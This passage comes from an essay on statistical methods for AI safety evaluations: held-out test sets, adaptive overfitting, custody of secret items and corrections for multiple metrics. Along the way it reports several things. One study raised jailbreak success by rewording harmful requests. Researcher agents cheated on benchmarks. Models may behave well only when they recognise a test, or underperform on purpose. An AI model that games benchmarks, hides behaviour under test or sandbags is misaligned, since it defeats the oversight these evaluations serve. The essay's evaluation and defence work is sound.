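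Golchin and Wetter tested the role of style more directly by rewriting requests from safety datasets to keep the harmful purpose but remove the phrases that give it away, such as "without getting caught". Across ten models, the average attack success rate on AdvBench was 3.86% with the original requests and 87.54% with the rewritten ones. On HarmBench, the rewriting raised it from 10.55% to 79.10%. On StrongREJECT, which they had not used when developing the rewriting method, it rose from 3.54% to 88.06%. However, StrongREJECT is only partly independent, since they describe it as a derivative of the older datasets.

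These results depend on the rewritten requests being as harmful as the originals. An AI grader judged whether each answer was unsafe and practical, and if it counted too many answers as both, the success rates are too high. Golchin and Wetter also work at Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI and so has a stake in the result. But the success rates rose by 70 to 85 points, so a moderate grading error wouldn't remove the effect. Holding out half of AdvBench would not have revealed the problem, because the held-out half would contain the same telltale phrases.

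### Separating the tests used to develop a fix from those used to judge it

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do the work of safety researchers. (A version on Anthropic's alignment blog has the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.) The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small models out of ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. For each failure, the study used three groups of tests:

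| Test | What the agents knew | How Chen and colleagues used it |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks | Their names and scores, but no test items | To develop the fix |
| One further benchmark | Nothing | To check the best fix, then to choose one for the final tests |
| Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour | Nothing | To judge the chosen fix |

For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the fix had closed. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. This discouraged fixes that worked on only one benchmark.

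The fix at the top of the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on the further benchmark for all ten failures. This was a fair test because the further benchmark had not been used to rank the fixes. Chen and colleagues then chose, from several leading fixes, the one that scored highest on that benchmark. They point out that this turned the benchmark into a validation set, one used to choose between candidates, and they relied on Petri for the final test. The chosen fixes reduced misbehaviour on Petri for almost every failure and conversation length.

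The study also shows why it matters how far the held-out set is separated from the data used in development. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A random split within that benchmark could easily have missed this.

Chen and colleagues overstate the protection when they write that an agent "cannot overfit a benchmark" because it never sees the test items. The agents saw their scores, and some resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 scored methods will look better than it is.

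The researchers excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent trajectories for cheating, which included building training data to imitate a benchmark and secretly using benchmark data. They could only exclude the cheating they detected. The agents and the monitor that approved their code were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have shared the agents' blind spots.

In a separate experiment with two larger models, the agents spent a week improving Petri scores directly. Those scores show that the agents could reach their target, but unlike the Petri scores in the main study, they aren't independent evidence that the fixes work. Even in the main study, each agent knew which failure it had to fix, and the final test looked for the same failure. It is much harder to tell whether a fix for deception also prevents a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has described yet.

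### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Angulo and colleagues leave it out of their five types because it gives the model no information about the answers. But it can distort a safety evaluation badly, because the model may behave well only when it detects a test.

Keeping test items secret doesn't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested, since it can do so without having seen the items before. An invented company, an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave or a request that reads like a benchmark may be enough of a clue. Newly written items have the same weakness if their authors write in the usual benchmark style.

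Suppose the new model would comply with 10% of the harmful requests in real use, as its predecessor does, but recognises half of the 500 requests as tests and refuses all of those. Its expected compliance rate in the evaluation is then 5%. If the predecessor recognises none, the developer will find a statistically significant improvement about 85% of the time, although the two models are equally dangerous to the public. Using more requests would make this false finding more likely. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a model that recognises the test could deliberately do badly.

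Evaluators can check how recognisable a test is by mixing its items with real conversations and asking the model, or a separate classifier, to tell them apart. If it can, the evaluators should make the items more realistic or draw them from real use. If it can't, the test is more credible, but a model that hides its behaviour during tests might also hide that it recognises them. Evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare its behaviour in runs with and without such remarks. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so it may also have recognised the test in some of the runs without remarks.

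## Whether to reserve a held-out set and how to keep it usable

Reserving a held-out set makes the final measurement less precise, because the developer can't use the same request for both tuning and testing. Suppose the developer in the running example puts 300 of its 500 requests into a development set and keeps 200 for the test, 20 from each subject area. At a true compliance rate of 10%, the standard error grows from 1.3 points to √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 points. The 95% interval widens from about ±2.6 points to ±4.2. If the predecessor's true rate was 5%, the developer would detect the doubling only about 48% of the time, compared with 85% if it tested on all 500. To avoid losing precision, it would need 800 requests, 300 for development and 500 for the test.

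### When a split is worth the price

In return, the split removes the bias that comes from tuning on the test items. If this bias is b points and the standard error is s points, the typical size of the total error is √(b² + s²). The total error is 2.1 points with 200 untouched requests, and it reaches the same size with all 500 requests when b is about 1.6. By this measure, the developer should split if it expects tuning to make the measured rate more than 1.6 points better than the true rate. The earlier example of picking the best of ten identical variants had a bias of about 2.1 points. A smaller bias can also justify a split, because this bias makes the safeguard look better than it is, while sampling error is equally likely to make it look better or worse.

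Training the model against the failure, adjusting a filter to block it, or tuning a grader can easily produce a bias of that size. If the developer revises the grader's instructions until its scores match human judgments on 300 answers, the match on those answers will overstate how well the grader agrees with people on other answers, so people need to label some of those too.

Reusing the set across releases creates the same problem more slowly. If the first evaluation shows that the model does badly on requests about fraud, the developer will try to improve its handling of fraud before the next release. The developer has then used the 500 requests to guide development, even though nobody trained the model on them.

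Running a frozen plan on all 500 requests works as well as reserving a held-out set if nothing was fitted to those requests. The developer could take its prompts, grader and cut-off from an earlier evaluation on other material, lock them and run the test once. Setting aside 300 requests would then make the result less precise without any benefit.

Cross-validation can sometimes avoid the choice. The developer divides the 500 requests into five groups of 100, tunes on four groups, measures on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has served as the test. All 500 requests contribute to the measurement, and no request influences the settings it is used to test. This works when software does the tuning from scratch each time, but not when a person does it, because after the first round they have already read the requests in the next test group.

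### Tuning on development items, then measuring once

Elicitation requires many trial runs with different prompts and tools. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the ten-member network mentioned in the first section, gave advice on it in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), this is the network's first best-practice document. It recommends three sets with no items in common:

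- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20% to 30%, for the final reported result

Evaluators shouldn't look at the evaluation set while tuning, and should record every setting they try and why they drop any of them. The network calls tuning on the same data as the final test "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation".

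With 500 requests, these percentages leave only 100 to 150 for the test, which gives a standard error of 2.4 to 3 percentage points at a true rate of 10%. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. But the size of the test set determines what the evaluator can claim, so it makes more sense to work out first how many test items are needed to support the claim and then tune on the rest.

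The document covers automated tests of what a model can do, mostly with existing benchmarks. It excludes tests of safeguards (including refusal tests like the running example), tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people. Most safety evaluations therefore fall outside it. The argument for separate sets still applies to them, but the percentages may not. Under those percentages, a suite of 50 agent tasks would have only ten in its test set, and the standard error at a 50% success rate would be 16 percentage points. Evaluators of such a suite would do better to tune on tasks from elsewhere and test on all 50.

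The document also leaves out how to interpret results. Suppose a model solves 60% of the tuning tasks and 40% of the evaluation tasks. The 40% is the better estimate of its success rate on new tasks with the tuned settings. The evaluator can tune further, but then needs new tasks for the next measurement. A success on a tuning task still shows that the model can do that task.

Software can keep held-out data separate from tuning when AI agents do the tuning. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent improves another agent's prompts, tools and code. The coding agent can't open the held-out data or edit the tests, and the system saves every version the agent produces. In the main experiments, the coding agent could request only eight evaluations per run. The paper reports that without such controls, agents risked contaminating the evaluation and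 exceeding their budgets.

### How repeated use wears out a set

Each time somebody sees how a version of a model or filter scores on the held-out set, they learn a little about the items. How much this matters depends on whether the scores influence later versions.

Suppose the developer fixes k versions in advance and tests all of them on n items. The probability that any measured rate is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

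> ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

which grows in proportion to √(log k / n). With 200 items, the largest error is at most 9.6 points for one version and 14.4 points for a hundred, with 95% confidence. (The formula holds for any true rate, so it gives wider margins than the earlier interval for a rate of 10%.) Asking a hundred times as many questions makes the error only one and a half times as large.

If the developer can react to the scores, the error can grow in proportion to √(k / n) instead. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show this with an attack on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. Applied to a safety filter, it works like this. The developer has 200 requests, half of them harmful, and builds filters that label each request by flipping a coin. It asks for every filter's score, keeps those that got at least half the labels right, and combines them by majority vote.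 On new requests all of these filters, including the combined one, are right 50% of the time. On the 200 old ones, the scores would be roughly as follows:

| Scores requested | Best single filter | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 55% |
| 100 | 59% | 65% |
| 500 | 61% | 81% |

The coin-flip filters are generated without using any scores, so only ordinary selection inflates the best one's score. But each filter that scored above half matches the true labels of those 200 requests slightly more often than chance. The majority vote combines these small advantages, and the developer needs the scores to know which filters have them. Using more requests would shrink each advantage, while making more queries would give the developer more of them to combine.

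An honest developer wouldn't build filters this way, but it could get a similar result by trying a hundred small changes and keeping every one that improved the score. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (Kooklan, 2026) gives an example from a contest to measure muscles in ultrasound images. Contestants could see their scores on 103 images during the contest, but the organisers ranked them on another 206. Of 20 small corrections that Kooklan made late in the contest, only nine changed the score in the same direction on both sets of images, about what chance would produce. A large correction to the geometry of the images improved the score on both sets.

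This is one contestant's account of his own entry. The re-test of ImageNet models, described in the previous section, found little sign of adaptive overfitting after years of reuse. It is therefore better to treat √(k / n) as a warning about the overfitting that feedback can cause than as a forecast. Blum and Hardt suggest that the results are milder because people learn little from each score when they check only whether a new version is well ahead of their previous best.

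### Two algorithms that ration feedback

Blum and Hardt turned this observation into an algorithm, the Ladder. It reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Suppose the step is 2 points and the developer's first filter lets through 10.5% of harmful requests. The Ladder rounds this to the nearest multiple of 2 and reports 10%. A second filter lets through 9%, which isn't enough of an improvement, so it reports 10% again. A third lets through 7.5%, which is enough, so it rounds the score and reports 8%.

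The reported score can improve only a limited number of times, so relatively few sequences of answers are possible. A developer who reacts to those answers in any given way could therefore submit only a limited set of versions. We can treat all of these versions as fixed in advance and apply the first formula to them. The resulting error is proportional to (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), which grows far more slowly with k than √(k / n) does.

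Choosing the step is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also give a version without one. It compares two submissions item by item and publishes the new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. If two filters disagree on 30 of 500 requests, the new one must classify at least six more of them correctly than the old one. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, this version's scores stayed within the range expected from chance, while Kaggle's ordinary scoring was badly wrong. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own. That competition had little overfitting, so the second test shows only that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already reliable.

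The reusable holdout, from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, allows any number of scores to be checked against the held-out set but reveals them only when something has gone wrong. The developer sees everything in its development set and submits a version for checking. The algorithm compares the version's rates on the two sets:

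1. If they differ by less than a threshold, say 3 points plus a small random amount, it returns the development rate, which the developer already knew.
2. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out rate with some random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
3. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

A filter with rates of 8% and 9.5% would therefore get the answer 8%. One with 4% and 10% would get an answer near 10%, and the developer would learn that the filter had overfitted. The noise keeps any single held-out item from influencing the answers much. Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided version, which a safety evaluator could set to react only when the held-out compliance rate is higher.

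Both methods assume that the items are independent random draws from one population. Safety suites often contain near-copies and clusters of similar requests, so 200 items may carry the information of far fewer. The sizes the proofs call for are also out of reach. The following figures come from putting the running example's needs into the published bounds, for an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence:

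| Method | Held-out items needed |
|---|---|
| 100 versions fixed in advance | about 1,700 |
| Ladder, 100 submissions | about 280,000 |
| Reusable holdout, 100 queries and a budget of ten | about 55 million |

The proofs use loose constants, so both methods should do better in practice than the proofs guarantee, as the Ladder did in the simulated attack. But a developer with 200 requests can't cite the proofs as assurance.

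Another drawback of the Ladder for safety work is that it hides regressions. If a new version complies with twice as many harmful requests as the best version so far, the Ladder still reports the best version's score. That is acceptable while the developer is trying out filters, but they need the current model's own compliance rate to make the final decision.

Neither method works if the engineers read the answers, because they learn far more about an item from a harmful answer than from a score. But they can't fix a serious failure without reading the answer.

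### Rules for a small set

A developer can still use both ideas informally. It can set a query budget in its evaluation plan, for example one check during development and one final measurement per release, and log every use. The budget should cover the whole company, because ten teams that share their scores are much like one participant with ten accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

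For the check during development, reporting only "pass" or "fail" is safer than reporting a score. The developer can react to each pass-fail answer in only two ways, so ten queries can lead to at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different versions. With 200 items, putting 1,023 into the first formula gives a margin of 16 points, compared with 9.6 for a single query. With exact scores, each answer has 201 possible values, so the margin for ten queries rises to 36 points by the same argument. These margins are worst cases.

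If the engineers read a failed answer, the request that produced it should move to the development set and be replaced with one from a reserve. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a test of Thai law with 1,670 items, offers a model for how large each set should be. Its held-out set, used to test 33 models, has 500 items, with 29 or 30 from each of 17 areas of law. Another 500, divided the same way, were released as a validation set, which leaves about 670 that could serve as a reserve. Keeping the held-out set secret gives limited protection here, because the items and answers come from court decisions that may be in the models' training data.

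Items can need replacing even if nobody leaks them. Two years after Akarajaradwong and colleagues built their previous benchmark, 2.3% of its citations no longer matched the law. A test of cyberattacks will age faster because companies patch the flaws it relies on. The developer should also retire a set when its query budget runs out, its items leak, or every model gets nearly the same score.

To check whether the old items are still usable, the developer can run one model on them and on fresh items from the reserve. With 200 of each and a rate of about 10%, only a gap of six percentage points or more would be statistically significant, so finding no significant gap doesn't prove that the old items are still good. After replacing items, the developer also has to run the previous model on the new ones, because otherwise a change in difficulty could be mistaken for a change in the model.

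### Who keeps the items

A developer that keeps its own held-out set can test unreleased models easily and often. It can assign the set to a team that doesn't train or tune anything, but outsiders have to take the developer's word that this team refused requests to see the set. Giving the set to an outside evaluator helps only if the evaluator controls access to it.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and had access to many of the problems and solutions. This became widely known only around the time OpenAI announced a striking score for its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. OpenAI may well have kept to this agreement, but readers couldn't check, and a developer with access to the problems can use them to guide its work without training on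 them. Epoch later set aside a held-out set whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have. When evaluators publish the first score on a benchmark, they should disclose who paid for the benchmark and who has seen it.

Even an independent evaluator usually has to send its items to the developer, because companies rarely hand over their models and instead provide access through an API. ARC Prize, whose puzzle games an earlier section described, therefore has three tiers of tasks. Anyone can practise on the public tasks. The fully private tasks are for competition entries that run offline on the organisers' side. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks through the companies' APIs, so these tasks leave its control, and how reliable the scores are depends partly on each company keeping its promises about stored data.

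Companies can promise not to log the prompts, but in August 2026 Google tried to make that promise unnecessary. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose software outsiders can verify cryptographically. The enclave hid the model's weights from the evaluators and the prompts from Google. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google couldn't see the answers either. The tests ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompt sets belonging to the Singapore AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry consortium. An earlier trial by Anthropic and UK AISI, in 2024, used only public material.

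These are the participants' own accounts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small model. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, so evaluators have to trust Google's hardware and the verification. An enclave also doesn't stop a test set from becoming less useful with repeated use, since the developer can still react to the scores. But it removes one of the main reasons to distrust a secret test of a closed model.

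In July 2026, NIST, a government agency with no model to sell, launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which outside groups supply unpublished datasets and companies voluntarily submit models for testing on them. The programme started with three tests and results from a single model, and will publish scores with measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026). According to its *FAQs*, NIST treats both the data and the models as controlled government information. In the same document, NIST warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

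AITE is not yet very useful for evaluating AI safety. Its first tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* describes it as focused on safety analysis. NIST also plans a public leaderboard. If companies can submit new versions often and see exact scores, the test data will lose their value as a held-out test, even if NIST keeps them secure.

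Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (since renamed), built a more directly relevant test with the company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the test, DualChem, as 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. Scale sells evaluations, but his argument is sound. However, Scale has already run about 30 leading models on DualChem, and any run through a company's API exposed the questions to that company. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* reports that the centre is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that keep models and test items confidential.

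### Errors, hazards and cost

The most serious objection to secret items is that outsiders can't find mistakes in them. Epoch's revision of FrontierMath in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A model that solves a problem correctly still fails if the answer key is wrong, so in a test of dangerous capabilities such errors can make a model look safer than it is. Publishing every item doesn't fully solve this, since SWE-bench Verified was public and still had many flawed tests.

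A random split helps here, because errors in the development set show roughly how many to expect in the held-out set. If outsiders find mistakes in 30 of 300 published requests, about 20 of the 200 secret ones probably have mistakes too. The evaluator can also pay independent experts to check the secret items under a confidentiality agreement, and publish each set after retiring it. Without at least one of these measures, a high score on a secret test deserves more trust than a low one, because memorisation can't easily explain the high score but a bad answer key could explain the low one.

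Some test items should stay secret even when there is no statistical reason to hold them out, because they would help an attacker. UK AISI summarises a proposal from Canada's AI safety institute that evaluators publish their aims and methods in full but withhold datasets on weapons and cyberattacks, along with details of successful jailbreaks. Such items can't go into a public development set, so checking them for errors depends on the few experts with clearance. Keeping them in an enclave or with a government custodian is worth the trouble even if the developer would never train on them.

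The cost of fresh requests is a harder problem. A developer that releases a model every three months and uses 200 fresh requests each time needs 800 a year, and experts have to write and check many of them. If it can't afford this, it can save fresh requests for the claims that a release decision depends on and run its routine comparisons on the old set. It should then report how often it has used the old set and avoid basing a threshold claim on it.

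## Correcting for many metrics

Testing many metrics can produce false positives even on fresh requests. Suppose the two models in the running example are equally safe on all ten metrics, the metrics are independent, and the developer tests each one at the 0.05 level. Each test has a 95% chance of finding no difference, so the chance that all ten find none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the other 40% of evaluations, the developer will find at least one difference that doesn't exist. With 50 metrics, the chance of at least one false positive rises to 92%.

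### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests, which statisticians call a family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the declared findings, with the share counted as zero when no findings are declared.

If nothing has changed between the two models, every finding is false and the two rates are equal, at 40% in the example. The rates differ when some effects are real. If an evaluation finds 40 real differences and two false ones, about 95% of its findings are correct, which is good enough if somebody will follow up each one. The same evaluation would count as a failure by the family-wise standard. That standard makes more sense when a single false finding could become the headline of a system card.

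### Three corrections on one list

Suppose the ten metrics give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.045, and five above 0.05. Without correction, the developer has five findings.

For ten tests, the Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by 10, which gives a cut-off of 0.005 for each. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most the sum of the separate chances, 10 × 0.005 = 5%, however the metrics are correlated.

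Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten metrics, it compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its cut-off. The chance of any false finding is still at most 5%, even though the cut-offs get looser. Suppose that seven of the ten metrics haven't really changed. At most three true findings can come before the first false one, so the cut-off at that point is no looser than 0.05/7. The chance that any of the seven gets below 0.05/7 is at most 7 × 0.05/7, or 5%.

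The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. For ten metrics and a target rate of 0.05, it compares the smallest p-value with 1 × 0.05/10, the next with 2 × 0.05/10, and so on. It then finds the last p-value within its limit and declares that metric and every metric before it significant.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
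| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |

Two findings remain significant under Bonferroni and Holm, and three under Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm keeps every finding that Bonferroni keeps and sometimes more, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a paper on automated evaluation, tested seven candidate decision rules against a risk limit of 2.5%. The largest p-value was 0.040. That rule failed under Bonferroni, where the cut-off was 0.007, but passed under Holm, where the cut-off was 0.05 because the other six rules had already passed.

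*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) applies the Benjamini-Hochberg method to a larger set of 166 tests, which measured whether training had stopped small models from changing their answers to please the user. Of these, 77 passed, all with p-values of 0.0228 or less. About four of the 77 could be false positives by this standard, and the method can't identify which. Bonferroni's cut-off would have been 0.0003.

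A correction for many metrics addresses only chance results. In one of these experiments, training made the model give the same answer to every question. Because it no longer changed its answer to please the user, its sycophancy score fell by 24 points under one prompt, which counted as a significant improvement, though Mytsyk and colleagues mark the result as a collapse. Under another prompt, the same model's sycophancy score rose by 24 points. All 166 tests were designed to detect only improvements, so none could have detected this increase.

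### When metrics overlap

The 40% figure is for independent metrics. Metrics calculated from the same 500 answers usually overlap, so their false positives tend to occur in the same evaluations, and more evaluations have none. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated a similar overlap with four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs of models at 0.05 gave at least one false positive in 19.2% of 2,000 simulations, compared with 26.5% for six independent tests. The pairs overlap because a model that scores high by chance will beat several others at once. A Bonferroni correction lowered the 19.2% rate to 4.2%.

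Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models on 1,497 real questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without correction, and three did with either Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three narrowly missed significance under another reasonable analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a cut-off of 0.0033. No decision should depend on a gap that small, so it's better to publish the p-values than just a list of which tests passed.

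With strongly overlapping metrics, Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. Max-T resampling takes the cut-off from the data instead:

1. For each request, flip a coin to decide whether to swap the two models' answers. If the models are equally safe, the swap makes no difference except by chance.
2. Recalculate the test statistic for all ten metrics (the difference between the models divided by its standard error) and record the largest, ignoring its sign.
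3. Repeat this 10,000 times and find the value that only 5% of the recorded statistics exceed.

A metric counts as significant if its original statistic exceeds that value. Every swap changes all ten metrics together, so the method preserves their correlations. With ten independent metrics, the cut-off is about 2.8 standard errors, close to Bonferroni's. If every pair of metrics had a correlation of 0.9, the cut-off would be about 2.4, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.017. The third metric on the list, with a p-value of 0.012, would then also be significant.

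The Romano-Wolf method refines this by dropping each metric once it is significant and recalculating the cut-off for the rest. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated eleven strategies to choose defaults for evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations compared every pair among three to 20 systems, on 15 to 1,000 items. For pass-or-fail data, Romano-Wolf had a family-wise error rate of 3.5%, closer to the 5% target than Bonferroni's 2.3%. But it identified the best system as significantly better than every other in only 22.8% of cases, compared with 21.0% for Bonferroni. A developer that wants more statistical power will probably gain more from extra requests than from a more refined correction.

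Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items, unless any system has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome. Many safety tests fall under this exception, since a model that gives three harmful answers to 500 requests has only three cases. For these tests, Arawjo prefers Shaffer's method, a version of Holm that takes into account which combinations of ties are possible. If models A and B differ, model C can't be equal to both. So after a test finds a difference between two of three models, at most one of the other two comparisons can be a true tie, and each can have a cut-off of 0.05 instead of 0.025. This doesn't work for ten metrics on the same two models, because a difference on one metric doesn't rule out ties on the others. Holm is a safe choice in that case.

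### Testing the primary metric first

The Bonferroni correction gives the primary metric the same 0.005 threshold as the least important secondary metric. A developer that has named a primary metric can instead test it first at the full 0.05. The FDA's guidance on trials with several endpoints describes two ways to do this.

In a fixed-sequence test, the developer puts the metrics in order before seeing any results. It tests the first at 0.05, tests each later metric at 0.05 only if the one before it was significant, and stops at the first failure. The chance of making any false finding is at most 5%, because the developer can't make one without getting a false positive on the earliest metric that hasn't really changed. Suppose the p-values, in order, begin 0.03, 0.001, 0.045, 0.21 and 0.004. The first three metrics are significant, including two that wouldn't be under Bonferroni, but the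 fifth doesn't count because the test stopped at the fourth.

The guarantee holds only if the developer chooses the order before seeing the scores. Ackerman and colleagues require the same when their software is used to compare systems in a chosen order, and they suggest ordering by something known beforehand, such as the number of parameters.

Gatekeeping tests the metrics in groups. The developer could test its primary metric at 0.05 and, if it is significant, apply Holm to the nine secondary metrics. If the primary metric is the one at 0.03, it is significant, and so are the secondary metrics at 0.001 and 0.004. If the primary metric has a p-value of 0.08, the developer cannot declare any secondary metric significant, even the one at 0.001.

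This is a good rule for a developer that wants to claim an improvement. But if the secondary metric with p = 0.001 shows that the model gives more help with weapons, evaluators should not ignore it because the primary metric failed. Tests for regressions should not depend on the primary metric's result.

### Which claims need a correction

A claim that at least one of the ten metrics improved, or that at least one got worse, needs a correction because a false positive on any of them is enough to make the claim seem true.

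A developer who wants to claim that every metric is below its limit can test each one at the 0.05 level without correcting for the number of metrics. Suppose there are ten metrics and the model is over its limit on only one, the compliance rate. The developer would make the false claim only if all ten tests gave favourable results, and the compliance rate test wrongly does so at most 5% of the time. Requiring favourable results on the other nine can only lower that chance. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

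As with any set of co-primary metrics, a safe model will often fail because it must pass every test. Even if each of ten independent tests has 90% power, a safe model will pass all ten only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing them all, each test needs about 98% power, which takes roughly one and a half times as many requests as 90% power. Overlap between the metrics helps, because a model that passes one test will then tend to pass the others.

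"No metric got worse" can mean two things. It can mean that none of the ten tests found a significant regression, in which case correction makes the claim easier to make and therefore less informative. It can also mean that the developer set a margin for each metric and showed that any regression is smaller than that margin. This is an "every metric" claim and needs no correction.

### How correction can hide a hazard

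Without correction, 500 requests for each model give the developer about an 85% chance of detecting a doubling of the compliance rate from 5% to 10%. With a Bonferroni correction for ten metrics, that chance falls to 58%, and the developer would need about 820 requests for each model to get back to 85%. If it added 40 metrics of no interest and corrected for all 50, it would detect the doubling only 39% of the time. A developer that would rather not find a regression can therefore make one harder to detect, while appearing rigorous, by correcting for a long list of metrics.

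Correction can also make whether one test is significant depend on the results of unrelated tests. *EnvOS* (2026), an audit of AI agents that operate computers, applies Holm to a family of 12 tests. Two of its planned comparisons could each produce at most eight disagreements between the two conditions. If all eight favoured the same side, the p-value would be 0.0078, which is too high for the first Holm cut-off of 0.0042. With that p-value, both comparisons would still pass if six other tests in the family were significant first. One small group of tasks can't reach significance in this family, whatever its results. *EnvOS* therefore labels any result that is significant within its own group but not in the whole family.

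A non-significant result after correction is especially weak evidence of no effect. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), an evaluation of guardrails, reports that 24 of its 54 comparisons remain significant after correction. One defence, ECSO, no longer has any significant benefit under realistic conditions, and the paper concludes that correction has "strengthened" its claim that the benefit disappears. Correction weakens that claim, because it makes a benefit harder to detect. The paper does include the uncorrected p-values in its tables, so readers can check for themselves.

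*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), a study of disagreement between human annotators, uses a better reporting rule. It draws a conclusion from a test only if the test has at least 80% power to detect an effect of a stated size after correction. Otherwise, it reports the estimate and its interval. Under this rule, the developer could not announce "no significant regression" based on a test with 58% power to detect a doubling.

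### Setting error rates by cost

Nothing about safety makes 0.05 the right cut-off. An evaluator could choose one by estimating the expected cost of mistakes on each metric:

> P(no change) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm + P(regression) × miss rate × cost of a miss

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the compliance rate has doubled from 5% to 10% and a 90% chance that it hasn't changed, and that missing the doubling is 20 times as costly as a false alarm. With 500 requests for each model and a one-sided test, the results are roughly as follows, with the cost of a false alarm set at 1:

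| Cut-off | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (Bonferroni for ten metrics) | 0.5% | 34% | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 9% | 0.22 |
| 0.11 | 11% | 4% | 0.18 |

A cut-off of about 0.11 gives the lowest expected loss. The corrected test's expected loss is almost four times as high, because it makes serious errors in order to avoid minor ones.

If the developer used a cut-off of 0.11 for each of ten independent metrics that hadn't changed, it would have a 69% chance of at least one false alarm. That is tolerable if an alarm only means rerunning one metric on fresh requests. The best cut-off would be stricter if every alarm delayed the release by three months. It is also stricter for a claim that the new model is safer, because false positives are then worse than false negatives.

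The 10% and the factor of 20 are guesses, and a developer could choose them to get the cut-off it wants, so it should state them in the evaluation plan, where others can challenge them. But a developer that uses 0.05 or Bonferroni also makes a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, without stating it.

### What counts as a family

All of these corrections depend on which tests belong together. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers a useful definition of a family: "a set of tests among which one could have chosen a winner". By this definition, a single comparison fixed in advance needs no correction, even if the same paper contains fifty others. Applied to a safety evaluation, it gives roughly the following answers:

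| Tests of different | One family if | Separate if |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | The developer will announce whichever one improved | The developer named one as primary |
| Models | The developer will pick out the best of several versions | Each model has its own release decision |
| Subgroups | The developer looks for a difference in any subject area | The plan named one area in advance |
| Releases | The developer keeps testing versions until one passes | Each release has one planned test |

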